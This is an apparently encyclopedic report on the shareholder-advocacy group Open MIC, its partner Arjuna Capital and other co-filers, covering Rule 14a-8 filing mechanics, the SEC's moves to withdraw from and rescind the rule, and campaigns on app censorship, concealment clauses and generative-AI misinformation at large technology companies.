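# Open MIC and the investors it files with: Arjuna Capital, other co-filers and parallel AI proposals

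## Who Open MIC and Arjuna Capital are, and how shareholders file a proposal together

Open MIC, short for the Open Media and Information Companies Initiative, is a small nonprofit in Canada and the United States that helps investors press technology companies over the social effects of their products. Its main tool is the shareholder proposal, a usually non-binding request that a shareholder puts to a vote at a company's annual meeting. Many proposals ask the board to publish a report on a risk. Open MIC helps investors file them at companies such as Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Arjuna Capital, an investment adviser in Massachusetts, has been one of those investors since 2016.

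Both organisations depend on Rule 14a-8, the US securities rule that determines when a company must print a shareholder's proposal in its own voting materials. The company sends those materials (the proxy statement and proxy card) to every shareholder before the meeting, so a filer with a few thousand dollars of stock can reach all the others at the company's expense. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, proposed abolishing the rule.

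### The two organisations

Michael Connor led Open MIC from its founding in 2007 until 15 December 2025, when Open MIC (2025) named Audrey Mocle executive director. Mocle, a lawyer in Toronto, had been deputy director since 2022. Before that she assessed the human rights effects of large companies' operations and ran the human rights programme at the Royal Bank of Canada. Connor stayed on as senior adviser and project director. Open MIC has two fiscal sponsors, Global Impact (a US tax-exempt charity) and Global Impact Canada. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that usually receives a project's donations and keeps its accounts. When Mocle took over, Open MIC was working on AI and workers' rights, privacy, AI-enabled disinformation, the environmental effects of data centres, and AI with both civilian and military uses.

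Open MIC works with investment managers, religious investors, foundations and pension funds, but it doesn't manage money for them. Its website lists filing proposals among the work it does jointly with shareholders. Only a shareholder can be the proponent of a proposal. An organisation without qualifying shares can act as a supporting organisation by doing the research, helping with the drafting or running the publicity. It can also submit the proposal as a shareholder's representative, if the shareholder authorises it to.

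Arjuna Capital manages money for clients. In MA Council of Nonprofits' *About Arjuna Capital*, the firm describes itself as a woman-led adviser to nonprofits, foundations and families, with B-Corp certification (a private label for social and environmental performance). An undated interview, Global Finance's *ESG's Impact On Investing*, introduces Natasha Lamb as its managing partner and its director of equity research and shareholder engagement. The best recent figure for its size is from a third-party directory, TrueAdvisor's *Natasha Lamb*, which in May 2026 listed $598.6 million in assets and 180 clients. In 2022 the total was probably nearer $357 million, since Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative's *Arjuna Capital* put 58% of the firm's assets at $207 million. Either way, Arjuna is a very small shareholder compared with the index funds that own large parts of every big technology company,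 but its size hardly matters for filing proposals under Rule 14a-8.

### One proposal, step by step

A foundation that has held $3,000 of a technology company's shares for four years owns enough stock, for long enough, to propose that the board report on the risks of the company's AI products. The SEC's rule, *Shareholder proposals*, requires a shareholder to have held at least $2,000 of stock for three years, $15,000 for two years, or $25,000 for one year. According to the SEC's guide, *Procedural Requirements and Resubmission Thresholds under Exchange Act Rule 14a-8* (2020), $2,000 held for one year was enough before the agency tightened the rule in 2020, so a shareholder of one year now needs more than twelve times as much.

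The foundation proves that it owns the shares with a letter from its bank or broker, and promises in writing to keep them until the meeting. If the foundation sells early, the company may refuse all its proposals for the next two calendar years. The proposal and its supporting statement can total at most 500 words, and must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of last year's proxy statement. The foundation must also offer times to talk with the company 10 to 30 days after filing.

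An adviser such as Arjuna can submit a proposal for a client, who signs a document that names the company, the meeting, the topic and the representative, and states the client's support. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting, and since the 2020 rule changes the SEC has counted representatives as persons for this purpose. An adviser with 180 clients can therefore submit only one proposal to Alphabet's annual meeting. Someone else has to file any second proposal it wants on the same ballot, which is one practical reason to work in a group. A supporting organisation that helps several filers with their drafts but submits nothing itself appears to fall outside the limit, although the rule also bars anyone from submitting a second proposal "indirectly".

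Other shareholders may join as co-filers by formally submitting the same proposal. Each must meet one of the ownership thresholds alone. The rule explicitly forbids pooling shares, so five investors with $1,000 each cannot combine their holdings to qualify. Having co-filers mainly helps in negotiation, since it shows the company that more than one owner cares enough to do the paperwork. It should also protect the proposal somewhat, because if the company finds a fault in the lead filer's proof of ownership, a co-filer with valid proof still has a valid filing. Co-filing uses up a shareholder's single proposal for that meeting, and it adds no space on the ballot and no votes beyond those the shareholder already had.

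Co-filers must either all offer the company the same meeting times or name a lead filer to engage with it on their behalf. The rule does not give the lead filer power to withdraw the other filings, so the co-filers have to agree on who may accept a deal. *Shareholder Proposals*, a 2011 SEC staff bulletin, included a procedure for ending a dispute before the SEC when a proposal has several proponents.

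The company can object to a defect in the paperwork. It has 14 days to notify the filer, who then has 14 days to fix it. The company can also argue that the rule lets it exclude the proposal because of its subject. The grounds include proposals that concern "ordinary business operations", that the company has already substantially carried out, or that duplicate another on the same ballot. Proposals that would bind the board may also be improper under state law. SEC staff assume that a recommendation is proper, so filers nearly always word their proposals as requests. To exclude a proposal, a company must send the SEC its reasons at least 80 days before it files its final proxy statement, and it bears the burden of proof. For decades companies used the same letter to make a no-action request, which asked SEC staff to agree not to object if the company left the proposal off the ballot. The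 staff's answer was not binding, but it usually settled whether the proposal went to a vote.

The talks may also succeed, in which case the company promises a policy or a report and the filers withdraw the proposal. Otherwise it goes to a vote, usually with a statement from the board opposing it. The filers can respond with an exempt solicitation, a public letter in which they urge other shareholders to support the proposal but don't seek authority to vote their shares. Someone must then present the proposal at the meeting. If nobody does, and there is no good reason for the absence, the company may exclude the filer's proposals for two calendar years.

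### Losing with a majority

Shareholders can resubmit a losing proposal if it received enough support. The threshold is 5% if shareholders have voted on the subject once in the past five years, 15% if they have voted twice, and 25% if they have voted three or more times. It applies only to the most recent vote, and only if that vote was less than three years ago.

These percentages are based on all votes cast, so they can understate support among outside investors at companies with multi-class shares. At Alphabet and Meta, for example, the founders hold shares with ten votes each, while ordinary shares on the market have one or none. If a company has 100 shares and the founders own ten of them, with ten votes each, while outside investors own the other 90, with one vote each, the founders have 100 of the 190 votes. If 70% of the outside investors support a proposal and the founders oppose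 it, it gets 63 votes, or 33%. If every outside investor supports it, it gets 47% and still loses.

The same ballot is therefore measured in two ways. The overall vote is the proposal's share of all votes cast, including the insiders' extra votes, and here it is 33%. The independent vote leaves the insiders out, and here it is 70%. The overall vote is a count, but the independent vote has to be estimated because companies publish only totals, not who voted which way. Analysts generally assume that the insiders cast all their votes against the proposal and subtract those votes. If some insiders abstained or voted in favour, the estimate is too high.

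Only the overall vote determines whether a proposal can be refiled. If every share in the imaginary company is voted and the founders always vote against, the thresholds work out as follows.

| Earlier votes on the subject | Overall vote needed to refile | Support needed among outside investors |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | about 11% |
| Two | 15% | about 32% |
| Three or more | 25% | about 53% |

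By the third vote, the filers must win a majority of the outside investors to keep the right to resubmit the proposal. Open MIC has also objected to the share structure itself. In a brief on SpaceX's stock-market listing, it argued that multi-class shares would leave a new generation of powerful technologies under the control of a few insiders, with no oversight.

### The rule since November 2025

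The SEC has pulled back from this process in stages. On 17 November 2025 its Division of Corporation Finance announced that for the coming season it would stop ruling on no-action requests, except those claiming that a proposal was improper under state law. It received no such requests. A company could still obtain a letter of no objection if it declared without qualification that it had a reasonable basis to exclude the proposal, and the staff took its word for this. On 14 August 2026 the division stopped issuing these letters too, though companies must still submit their reasons for excluding a proposal. The division explained in its *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance's Role* (2026) that it wanted its staff to concentrate on reviewing companies' filings, and that there was enough past guidance for both sides to work from.

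The law firm Fenwick concluded in *SEC to Discontinue Responding to Rule 14a-8 No-Action Requests* (2026) that a filer and a company that disagree about excluding a proposal can now settle the dispute only in court. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR), a coalition of religious and other investors, complained in its *Statement on the SEC's Decision to Discontinue Responding to No-Action Requests* (2026) that both sides had lost an orderly process. Small filers probably lose more than large companies, which have lawyers on hand. A foundation with $3,000 of stock has to decide whether a 500-word proposal is worth a lawsuit.

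Exempt solicitations have also become harder to circulate. Shareholders with more than $5 million of a company's stock must file a notice of such a letter with the SEC, which puts it on EDGAR, the agency's public filing system. Smaller holders used to file voluntarily, and the law firm Goodwin recounts in *SEC Staff Reverses Position on Voluntary Notices of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) that the staff had no objection as recently as January 2025. Since 23 January 2026 the staff have objected to these voluntary notices because they seemed to be "primarily a means to generate publicity" (quoted in The Pomerantz Monitor, 2026). A shareholder may therefore be able to put a proposal on the ballot with $2,000 of stock, but needs more than $5 million of it to post a letter supporting the proposal on EDGAR. The letters remain legal, and ICCR has told its members to keep writing them and to distribute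 them by other means.

The SEC then proposed, on 16 September 2026, to rescind Rule 14a-8 altogether. In its announcement, the SEC (2026) argued that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and intrudes on state law, which ordinarily governs what shareholders may vote on. In *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8, Amend Rule 14a-4*, the chairman, Paul Atkins (2026), denied any wish to silence shareholders. He argued that states should write their own rules, and that competition to attract companies will give them a reason to do it well. He also rejected milder reforms such as higher ownership thresholds because, he said, they would keep the SEC deciding questions that belong to the states. In a fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the agency added policy reasons, including that people now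 use the rule to influence dealings between companies and shareholders in ways its makers did not intend. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the proposal in *U.S. Chamber Welcomes SEC's Rule 14a-8 Shareholder Proposal Rulemaking* (2026) and blamed "special interests" for exploiting the rule at shareholders' expense.

The same package would let management use the proxies it collects to vote on proposals that aren't on its own card, unless a shareholder ticks a box to refuse. A separate proposal would stop shareholders from filing notices of exempt solicitation on EDGAR, regardless of how many shares they hold.

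Investors who object to the SEC's proposal to rescind Rule 14a-8 mostly argue that the rule is useful. ICCR's chief executive, Josh Zinner, whose statement appears in Wokaty (2026), *ICCR Responds to the SEC's Proposal to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, said five decades of talks under the rule had led to governance policies that many industries now treat as best practice. In *Lobby Day*, the shareholder advocate James McRitchie (2026) criticized the SEC for estimating savings of about $39.6 million a year, or some $49,000 per proposal, without putting a dollar value on any benefit. He cites research that links the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% abnormal return on the company's shares. This is a fair reply to the SEC's one-sided estimate, but the research concerns proposals that passed and changed how a company is run, so it is little evidence of the value of requesting a report on AI.

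The outcome may depend on the SEC's legal authority rather than the economics. If the SEC is right that it never had the authority, the rule falls however useful it was, and only Congress can replace it. McRitchie includes a federal statute among his requests. If the SEC is wrong, a court could stop the repeal, and experts told Webb and Gambetta (2026), in *SEC shareholder proposal changes*, that litigation might at least pause it. Market participants also warned them of a "race to bottom" between states, a more critical view of the competition Atkins describes. States attract companies by pleasing the managers who choose where to incorporate, and those managers seldom want more proposals.

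Public comment closed on 20 November, and as of 2 December 2026 the SEC had issued no final rule. Andrew Behar (2026), in *As You Sow CEO*, thought one likely because Republican presidents appointed every sitting commissioner. Behar runs As You Sow, a nonprofit that files many proposals of its own, and he describes a website, Proxy Open Exchange, where shareholders can post proposals that companies leave out of their proxy statements. McRitchie expects a vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. A company that sent out its last proxy statement in mid-April has a mid-December deadline for proposals, so shareholders are now preparing 2027 proposals under a rule that may no longer apply by the meeting. McRitchie has asked that the current rule govern proposals already submitted.

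## How Open MIC assembles and supports a group of filers

Open MIC connects people who understand a problem with a technology to shareholders in a company that can address it. It describes its method only in outline, but its campaigns tend to follow the same sequence. Its role varies widely, from filing a proposal itself to buying advertisements for someone else's proposal.

### From research to the annual meeting

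Open MIC starts with research, consulting the communities that a product harms, along with academics, organisers, elected officials and technology policy specialists. It says it follows the affected groups' lead, but outsiders can't check how much influence those groups have over the choice of subject. Much of the evidence in the finished proposals comes from newspaper investigations and human rights organisations.

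Open MIC then needs a company where the proposal can be filed, which may not be the one that runs the product. In 2021 Open MIC campaigned for proposals at Home Depot, a large advertiser, and Omnicom, which manages advertising budgets for others. The filers wanted independent reports on whether the two companies' advertising contributed to rights violations on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Mark Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders at Facebook's parent company, as Fortune pointed out in 2022, but he has no such power at the companies that advertise on Facebook.

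An eligible shareholder has to lead the filing, and Open MIC often returns to the same investor for the same subject. Azzad Asset Management, an investment adviser in Virginia, led a proposal about Google's plan for a censored search engine in China, and Open MIC publicised the proposal. Azzad later filed proposals at Google's parent company, Alphabet, over content that governments wanted removed, and then at Apple over apps.

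Open MIC also helps draft proposals. In 2021 it worked with Investor Advocates for Social Justice (IASJ), a nonprofit that files for religious investors, to develop a proposal on Microsoft's contracts with police and immigration authorities. Co-filers often come from ICCR. In 2020 IASJ and the Sisters of St. Joseph of Brentwood filed a proposal at Amazon about customers who might use its technology to violate human rights. Eight co-filers from ICCR joined them, and Open MIC was a supporting organisation.

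The investors filed the Microsoft proposal in June 2021 and withdrew it before a vote because Microsoft agreed in October to commission an independent human rights assessment and publish it in 2022. After a withdrawal, investors' main leverage over a company is the ability to file again. When the assessment was late, Open MIC publicly asked for a timetable that would leave investors time to refile if the result was inadequate.

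If the talks fail, Open MIC lobbies other shareholders, asset managers and proxy advisers (firms that advise large investors on how to vote). It has also appealed to company insiders. In 2022, Alphabet's shareholders voted on a proposal from the US-based Nathan Cummings Foundation for an independent audit of the company's effects on racial equity. Open MIC publicly urged Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, and its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, to vote for the proposal or abstain. The proposal failed, although Open MIC estimated that it won about 64.3% of the independent vote.

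The filers can ask a specialist to present the proposal at the meeting, as they did at Apple. Afterwards they decide whether to refile, based on the vote and what the company has offered in the meantime.

### Four campaigns, four kinds of involvement

Open MIC filed the proposal itself at Axon, which makes Taser stun guns. In June 2022, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser-armed drones that it might install in schools. Axon's AI ethics board had recently opposed a much smaller pilot after a year of deliberation, and nine of its 13 members resigned after the announcement. Axon paused the project, then resumed it months later with a new advisory group.

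Most of Open MIC's proposals request a report or better disclosure, but this one asked Axon to stop developing the drones and drop its plans to sell them. Open MIC argued in its letter to shareholders, *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-103* (2023), that management had ignored its own safeguards and that a single injured child could lead to lawsuits and lasting damage to the company's reputation. It also complained that Smith had no real plan for getting a drone through a locked classroom door. He had suggested putting one in every room, like a smoke detector. Open MIC filed the letter with the SEC voluntarily, which small shareholders can no longer do.

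The Axon proposal received 13.67% of the vote in May 2023, according to PRI, a UN-backed network of investors. Open MIC calls this nearly 14% of the *independent* vote, but its own profile of Axon lists a single class of shares with one vote each, so the figure looks like the overall vote. It was well above the 5% needed to refile after a first vote. Axon did not give up on drones, however, and by September 2023 it had bought a military drone maker, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023).

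Open MIC also filed a proposal at Interpublic, an advertising group whose subsidiary Acxiom is a data broker with information on more than 2.5 billion people. After the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, police in states that banned abortion might have wanted data on people's reproductive health. Open MIC asked Interpublic to disclose more about what Acxiom collects. Several months later, Interpublic published a statement on data ethics and privacy, and Open MIC withdrew its proposal. Open MIC itself judged that this statement of principles met the investors' demands, although they had wanted a report.

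Amazon faced 18 shareholder proposals in 2023, a record for one company, and Open MIC worked on two of them in different roles. It co-filed one with the Adrian Dominican Sisters, a Catholic order. That proposal asked Amazon to disclose more about the products and reviews it removes, especially under government pressure. The other called for an independent report on how Amazon checks that customers won't use its surveillance technology to violate rights. IASJ filed it for the American Baptist Home Mission Society, and Open MIC ran a digital advertising campaign to support the proposal.

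In 2025 Open MIC supported two investment firms, Trillium Asset Management and Zevin Asset Management, in filing a shareholder proposal at Alphabet. The firms asked how the company would meet its 2030 climate goals while its data centres used more and more electricity. Alphabet had pledged in 2020 to halve its emissions, but Trillium said they had risen 51%. *Investors Press Amazon, Microsoft and Google on Water, Power Use* (Jessop, Volcovici and Mukherjee, 2026) reports that nearly a quarter of independent shareholders voted for the proposal. Trillium filed a similar one in December 2025.

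### The recurring partners

Some partners contribute shares, and others mainly contribute staff, contacts or publicity.

| Partner | What kind of body it is | What it brings |
|---|---|---|
| Azzad Asset Management | Investment adviser in Virginia with a social responsibility mandate | Shares, and years of filing on censorship |
| Ekō | International campaign group, formerly SumOfUs | Publicity and online supporters; it also files |
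| Trillium Asset Management | Boston investment firm with more than $4 billion under management | Shares and full-time shareholder advocates |
| Zevin Asset Management | Smaller Boston firm for socially minded clients | Clients' shares and a second name on a filing |
| SHARE | Canadian nonprofit that represents institutional investors | Access to pension funds and other large owners |
| Storebrand | Norwegian pension and investment group | Far larger shareholdings than the US advisers |
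| Vancity | Financial cooperative in Vancouver | Shares, through its investment arm |
| Nathan Cummings Foundation | Private US foundation | An endowment, and a willingness to go to court |
| Investor Advocates for Social Justice | Nonprofit for religious investors | Drafting, and authority to file for its members |
| ICCR | Coalition of religious and other investors | A supply of co-filers |

The Nathan Cummings Foundation sued Axon in 2026, and its readiness to sue may become more useful now that SEC staff no longer rule on exclusions. Such suits were sporadic under the old process, according to *Nathan Cummings Foundation v. Axon Enterprise, Inc* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

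### Apple's removed apps, from filing to disclosure

Azzad's proposal at Apple is the best-documented example of the whole process, because the SEC (2021) released the correspondence. *The New York Times* reported in May 2021 that about 55,000 active apps had disappeared from Apple's Chinese App Store since 2017, some of them tools for organising protests or getting around internet censorship. Apple removed many of these without a government request. In its transparency report for the first half of 2020, Apple said it had removed 152 apps at China's request, but did not identify them.

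Azzad filed a proposal with Apple on 1 September 2021, asking the company to explain the number and categories of apps it removed "in response to or in anticipation of government requests" where the removals might limit free expression or access to information. In its letter, Azzad named itself lead filer and told Apple that any co-filers would authorise it to speak for them. It copied the letter to Open MIC and ICCR.

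A week later Apple's lawyers objected to Azzad's proof of ownership. The custodian had used a name that wasn't on the official list of record holders, and had put a comma in "Apple Inc." Azzad sent a corrected letter the same afternoon.

In October Apple asked SEC staff to let it exclude the proposal, arguing that its reports already did what Azzad wanted. The staff had accepted a similar argument from Apple in December 2020 about a broader proposal on free expression. Azzad's lawyer, Sanford Lewis, replied that Azzad's proposal was more specific. Apple's reports covered only removals that governments had requested, so they left out apps that Apple took down on its own initiative. Apple had described the requests from China as mostly concerning "pornography or other illegal content", and Lewis pointed out that "other illegal content" could include almost any political app. The staff refused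 Apple's request on 21 December.

Azzad and Open MIC each wrote to shareholders before the meeting, according to iMore's *Shareholders urge Apple to adopt revised transparency reports for App removals*. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now, a digital rights group, presented the proposal, and Open MIC helped her make a video supporting it.

Apple counted 3.04 billion votes in favour (31.7%) and 6.55 billion against. The vote took place on 4 March 2022, though Open MIC has in places dated it to 2021, the year of the filing. Open MIC and Azzad Asset Management's *Azzad commends Apple shareholders for transparency vote* (2022) called the result a strong showing for a first-time proposal. The wording was new, but Lewis had told the SEC that 40% of voting shareholders supported a related proposal on free expression in 2020. Investors were therefore already interested in the subject, and the narrower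 request received less support.

The group filed again for the 2023 meeting, this time with Open MIC as a co-filer. The others were SumOfUs, Mercy Investment Services, Tulipshare and two Catholic orders. The group withdrew the proposal in January 2023 because, according to Open MIC's *Apple Commits to App Store Transparency Improvements*, Apple had promised fuller figures on app removals, with reasons, within the year. City A.M.'s *Apple promises more transparency on removal of apps from App Store* reports that Apple would also disclose the authorities and laws behind the removals.

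Apple largely kept this promise. In May 2023 it published its *2022 App Store Transparency Report*, which lists 1,474 apps removed after government demands, 1,435 of them in mainland China. Of the Chinese removals, 1,276 were games without a required licence. A data file gives the government body and the law behind each set of demands.

Apple has continued to publish the reports every year. Russia accounted for seven removals in 2022 and, according to heise online's *Apple's App Store transparency report*, 171 in 2024. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* lists 1,213 for Russia, more than half the world total of 2,045, while China's number has fallen to 196. Without these figures, an investor worried about Apple's dealings with authoritarian governments would have had trouble knowing to look at Russia first.

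The investors deserve only part of the credit for Apple's App Store transparency report. A 2021 legal settlement with developers already required Apple to publish one annually, as MacRumors' *Apple Publishes First-Ever App Store Transparency Report* (2023) explains. Under the settlement, the report had to cover rejected apps, closed accounts, search data and the total number of removals. The investors probably had more influence over the breakdown by government body and law.

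They also settled for less than they had first requested. The annual reports don't separately count apps that Apple removes because it expects a government to object, although those removals prompted the original proposal. Any such apps are included in the general total, which was 186,195 in 2022, and their number is hard to estimate. AppleCensorship's *Taken Down* says a monitoring project found more than 9,000 removals where Apple had reported 1,060 apps, with government-led censorship suspected in only several hundred cases.

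### Nine companies and one secrecy clause

During the 2021–22 season Open MIC helped run a much larger campaign against contract clauses that stop employees from talking about harassment or discrimination at work. It formed the Transparency in Employment Agreements Coalition with the investor consultancy Whistle Stop Capital, the Australian philanthropy Minderoo Foundation, and Earthseed, a consulting firm whose founder, Ifeoma Ozoma, had worked on California's law against such clauses. The coalition worked with shareholders to approach companies including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Etsy, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Twitter. In many cases the shareholders filed proposals asking for a public report on the risks of these "concealment clauses".

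This arrangement works well when many companies share a problem. The research and basic argument need doing only once, different shareholders can file at different companies, and a concession from one company helps in talks with the next. Salesforce, for example, agreed early on to extend the protections of California's Silenced No More Act to all its US employees, and the shareholders withdrew the proposal that Whistle Stop Capital had filed.

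The votes were unusually high. The proposal passed at IBM with 65% and at Twitter with 69%, by Open MIC's figures. At Meta it received 62% of the independent vote but failed. At Apple it passed with 50.04%, a margin of about 7.4 million votes out of 9.6 billion. Shareholders at the same meeting rejected Azzad's proposal on apps.

Open MIC overstated the effect of these victories when it concluded that they "ensure that hundreds of thousands of employees" can now speak out. A non-binding vote for a report on risks doesn't release anybody from a contract. Salesforce's employees gained more from a proposal that never reached the ballot.

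### What the public can't see

The Apple correspondence identifies the lead filer and the lawyer, but not who wrote the proposal. Open MIC received a copy of the filing letter, but its role could have been anything from writing the first draft to staying informed. In other campaigns, Open MIC says it "supported", "partnered with" or "organized" filers, which doesn't show who wrote those proposals either.

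Open MIC also doesn't disclose on its campaign pages whether partners pay it or it pays them, who pays for legal work like Lewis's 12-page reply to Apple, or whose shares it used to file at Axon and Interpublic. Its Axon letter gave the address of the Tides Center, a charity that hosts other organisations' projects.

The groups don't publish rules for settling disagreements. Azzad could speak for its co-filers at Apple, but outsiders don't know whether all seven organisations had to approve the withdrawal, or whether any wanted to hold out until Apple agreed to report the removals it makes in anticipation of government requests. None of them appears to have published the agreement, so anyone checking Apple's reports against its promise has to rely on summaries from the investors and the press.

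## The proposals with Arjuna Capital from 2016, and the 2026 proposal with Vancity

Arjuna Capital and Open MIC have worked together mostly on false and harmful material on the largest technology platforms. Arjuna usually led the filing. Open MIC at first helped without filing, but by 2023 it described itself as one of the filers. In 2026, Open MIC returned to the subject as a supporting organisation for a proposal that Vancity Investment Management filed at Alphabet.

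### From fake news to the metaverse

Arjuna was already known in the technology industry for its proposals on equal pay for women. On 29 December 2016 it filed a proposal about fake news at Alphabet, and on 2 February 2017 a similar one at Facebook, both in partnership with the investment firm Baldwin Brothers. It wanted the companies to report on how fabricated stories affected democracy and free speech, and on the risk that new public policy would pose to their businesses. Open MIC said in *Fake News Is Focus Of New Shareholder Advocacy Push* (2017) that it was "assisting" Arjuna.

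In October 2017, Arjuna filed broader proposals at Facebook, Alphabet and Twitter. They covered election interference and hate speech as well as fake news, and asked each company to review how it governed content. Open MIC's *Facebook, Google and Twitter Investors Demand Answers and Accountability* names the Illinois State Treasurer's office as co-filer at Facebook and says that Open MIC worked with the filers. New York State's public pension fund co-filed at Alphabet. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), a leading proxy adviser, recommended a vote for the Alphabet proposal because the company seemed to address controversies only after they broke. *Investors Confront Google, YouTube On Volatile Risks From Online Content, Fake News* (Arjuna Capital, 2018) reports 36% support on 30 May 2018, the date of Twitter's meeting, and 30% of the independent vote on 31 May, the date of Facebook's.

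Two years later the investors asked Alphabet and Facebook each to nominate a director with recognised expertise in human or civil rights. Open MIC "organized" the proposals alongside Arjuna, according to its *Shareholders Tell Google and Facebook* (2020). Natasha Lamb of Arjuna said that three years of warnings about content had not been enough. Shareholders voted on the same request again in 2021. It received 4.06% of the overall vote at Facebook, according to PRI's *Human/Civil Rights Expert on Board at FACEBOOK, INC*, and 10.30% at Alphabet, according to PRI's *Nomination of Human Rights and/or Civil Rights Expert to Board*.

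In December 2021 Arjuna filed a proposal at Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, on behalf of a client, Anthony Cortese. Storebrand, SHARE and SumOfUs co-filed it, and Open MIC helped develop it. Meta was spending about $10 billion that year on the metaverse, a planned set of virtual worlds. The filers asked for a third-party assessment of the psychological and human rights harms to users, and then a second advisory vote on whether to continue the project.

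Meta asked SEC staff to let it exclude the proposal as ordinary business. Its lawyers argued that managers, not shareholders, decide which products to build, and that the harms were theoretical because the products did not exist yet. Sanford Lewis, who had represented Azzad against Apple, replied for Cortese that the project's effects on society made it more than a product decision. The staff agreed with Lewis in April 2022, finding that the proposal "transcends ordinary business matters" (SEC, 2022), so Meta had to put it to a vote.

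### The generative AI proposal

Generative AI systems produce text, images, audio or video on request. The investors worried that chatbots invent facts (misinformation) and that people can use the same tools to make convincing lies (disinformation). More than 50 elections were due around the world in 2024.

Their proposal asked the board to publish a report within a year of the meeting and update it annually. The report would assess the risks to the company's operations and finances, and to public welfare, from its role in spreading false material through generative AI. It would also explain what the company planned to do about the harms and how it would measure whether those steps worked. The request for measurement mattered most in the later arguments because all three companies already had policies on the subject.

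Microsoft's shareholders voted first. Open MIC's *Ahead of This Year’s Elections, Shareholders Demand Transparency from Big Tech* names Arjuna as lead filer at all three companies and lists Azzad, Ekō and Open MIC as the other filers of the Microsoft proposal. Microsoft's proxy statement, which the technology news site GeekWire reproduced, mentions only "Arjuna Capital and a co-filer", so some of these partners may formally have been supporters rather than co-filers.

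Microsoft's board objected that its existing and forthcoming reports already did what the filers wanted. Arjuna Capital replied that those reports made generic commitments to responsible AI but did not fully assess the risks or evaluate the company's safeguards. Krist Novoselic, the former bassist of Nirvana and a long-time Microsoft shareholder, presented the proposal on 7 December 2023. It won 21.20% of the vote, according to PRI's *AI impact on misinformation and disinformation at Microsoft Corporation*. Microsoft has a single class of common stock, so founders have no extra votes that could distort this figure. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the New York City Comptroller's office and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted in favour.

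Arjuna, Open MIC and Ekō then took the proposal to Meta and Alphabet. *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024) quotes both boards' objections. Meta pointed to its "five pillars of Responsible AI", the board's oversight of them and the company's spending on safety, and concluded that a report would add nothing for shareholders. Alphabet replied that it had risk frameworks, product policies and tools, tested its models before launch, and already reported publicly on this work.

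The filers answered that outsiders could not tell whether any of this succeeded. Open MIC argued in a guide for investors, *2024 Shareholder Resolutions on Generative AI & Disinformation* (Open MIC, 2024), that principles and voluntary pledges mean little if nobody can check that a company keeps them. It cited the AI Elections Accord, in which technology companies pledged to combat deceptive AI content in the 2024 elections but set no timelines or deadlines. Open MIC also complained that companies tend to deal with harms after releasing a product, though they could have assessed them during development.

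The filers had the better argument on measurement, because in the passages Goldman quotes, neither board gave a figure for how well its safeguards worked. The filers' evidence of financial harm was weaker. The guide cites a $90 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after an embarrassing failure of its Gemini AI, but a sudden drop in a share price doesn't show lasting damage.

ISS recommended that Meta shareholders support the proposal. In May 2024 it received 16.7% of the overall vote and 53.6% of the independent vote, according to Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META*. Another Open MIC release, *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (Open MIC, 2024), gives the independent vote as 56.3%, but this probably swaps two digits, since Open MIC's later pages use 53.6%. For the June vote at Alphabet, Open MIC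 gives an independent vote of 45.7%, and PRI's *Report on Generative AI Misinformation/Disinformation Risks* gives an overall vote of 17.61%.

### Back to Microsoft

In May 2024, five months after the first vote, Microsoft published its first Responsible AI Transparency Report. Open MIC notes that the report covers several of the same issues as the proposal, but doesn't claim that it was a response, and Microsoft did not present it as one.

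Open MIC, Arjuna and Ekō refiled at Microsoft in July anyway. The company had described its procedures, but the investors wanted results, and Open MIC gives several examples of what was missing. Microsoft explained how it looks for "jailbreaks", tricks to get around a model's safeguards, but not how often jailbreaks succeed. It disclosed that employees had flagged more than 300 potentially harmful uses of its products in 2023, without saying what the uses were or how many of the warnings managers upheld. It mentioned 30 "responsible AI tools" but did not define them.

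One case study did meet the investors' standard, because an outside tester had measured a problem and readers could see how much Microsoft's remedy had reduced it. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of information, found that Microsoft's image generator Designer produced harmful content in 12% of test scenarios. After Microsoft changed the safety settings, the rate fell to 3.6%. Open MIC wanted the rest of the report to measure problems and remedies in the same way, every year, so that investors could compare results.

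Support was lower in the second vote, on 10 December 2024. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2024), the filing in which it reported the results to the SEC, shows 956.6 million votes in favour and 4,167.6 million against, or 18.67% support. Microsoft's new report may have satisfied some investors who had supported the first proposal, but the totals don't show why support fell. Shareholders were still interested in AI, since a proposal at the same meeting on where Microsoft gets its AI training data received 36.19%.

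The filers could still have resubmitted the proposal, because it received 18.67% of the vote and a proposal needs 15% after its second vote. Open MIC's campaign page, which runs to 2026, lists no newer joint proposal with Arjuna, but Open MIC still names the firm as a partner in the generative AI campaign. The two may have had no new filing to announce, or may have talked to companies in private.

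### ExxonMobil sues Arjuna

While Meta's and Alphabet's shareholders were considering the AI proposal, Arjuna was defending a lawsuit over a climate proposal. Arjuna and Follow This, a Dutch shareholder group, had filed the proposal at ExxonMobil, asking it to cut emissions faster. In January 2024 Exxon sued both in federal court in Texas. It asked the court to declare that it could leave the proposal off the ballot, instead of making a no-action request to SEC staff. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Suit Targeting Activist Group Arjuna Tossed by Judge* (2024) calls this use of the courts "novel".

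Exxon argued that the proposal concerned its ordinary business and that it repeated requests shareholders had overwhelmingly rejected in 2022 and 2023. According to Manifest's *Exxon lawsuit against shareholder activist voided* (2024), Exxon also complained that the filers had become shareholders only to put forward proposals that would "diminish the company's existing business".

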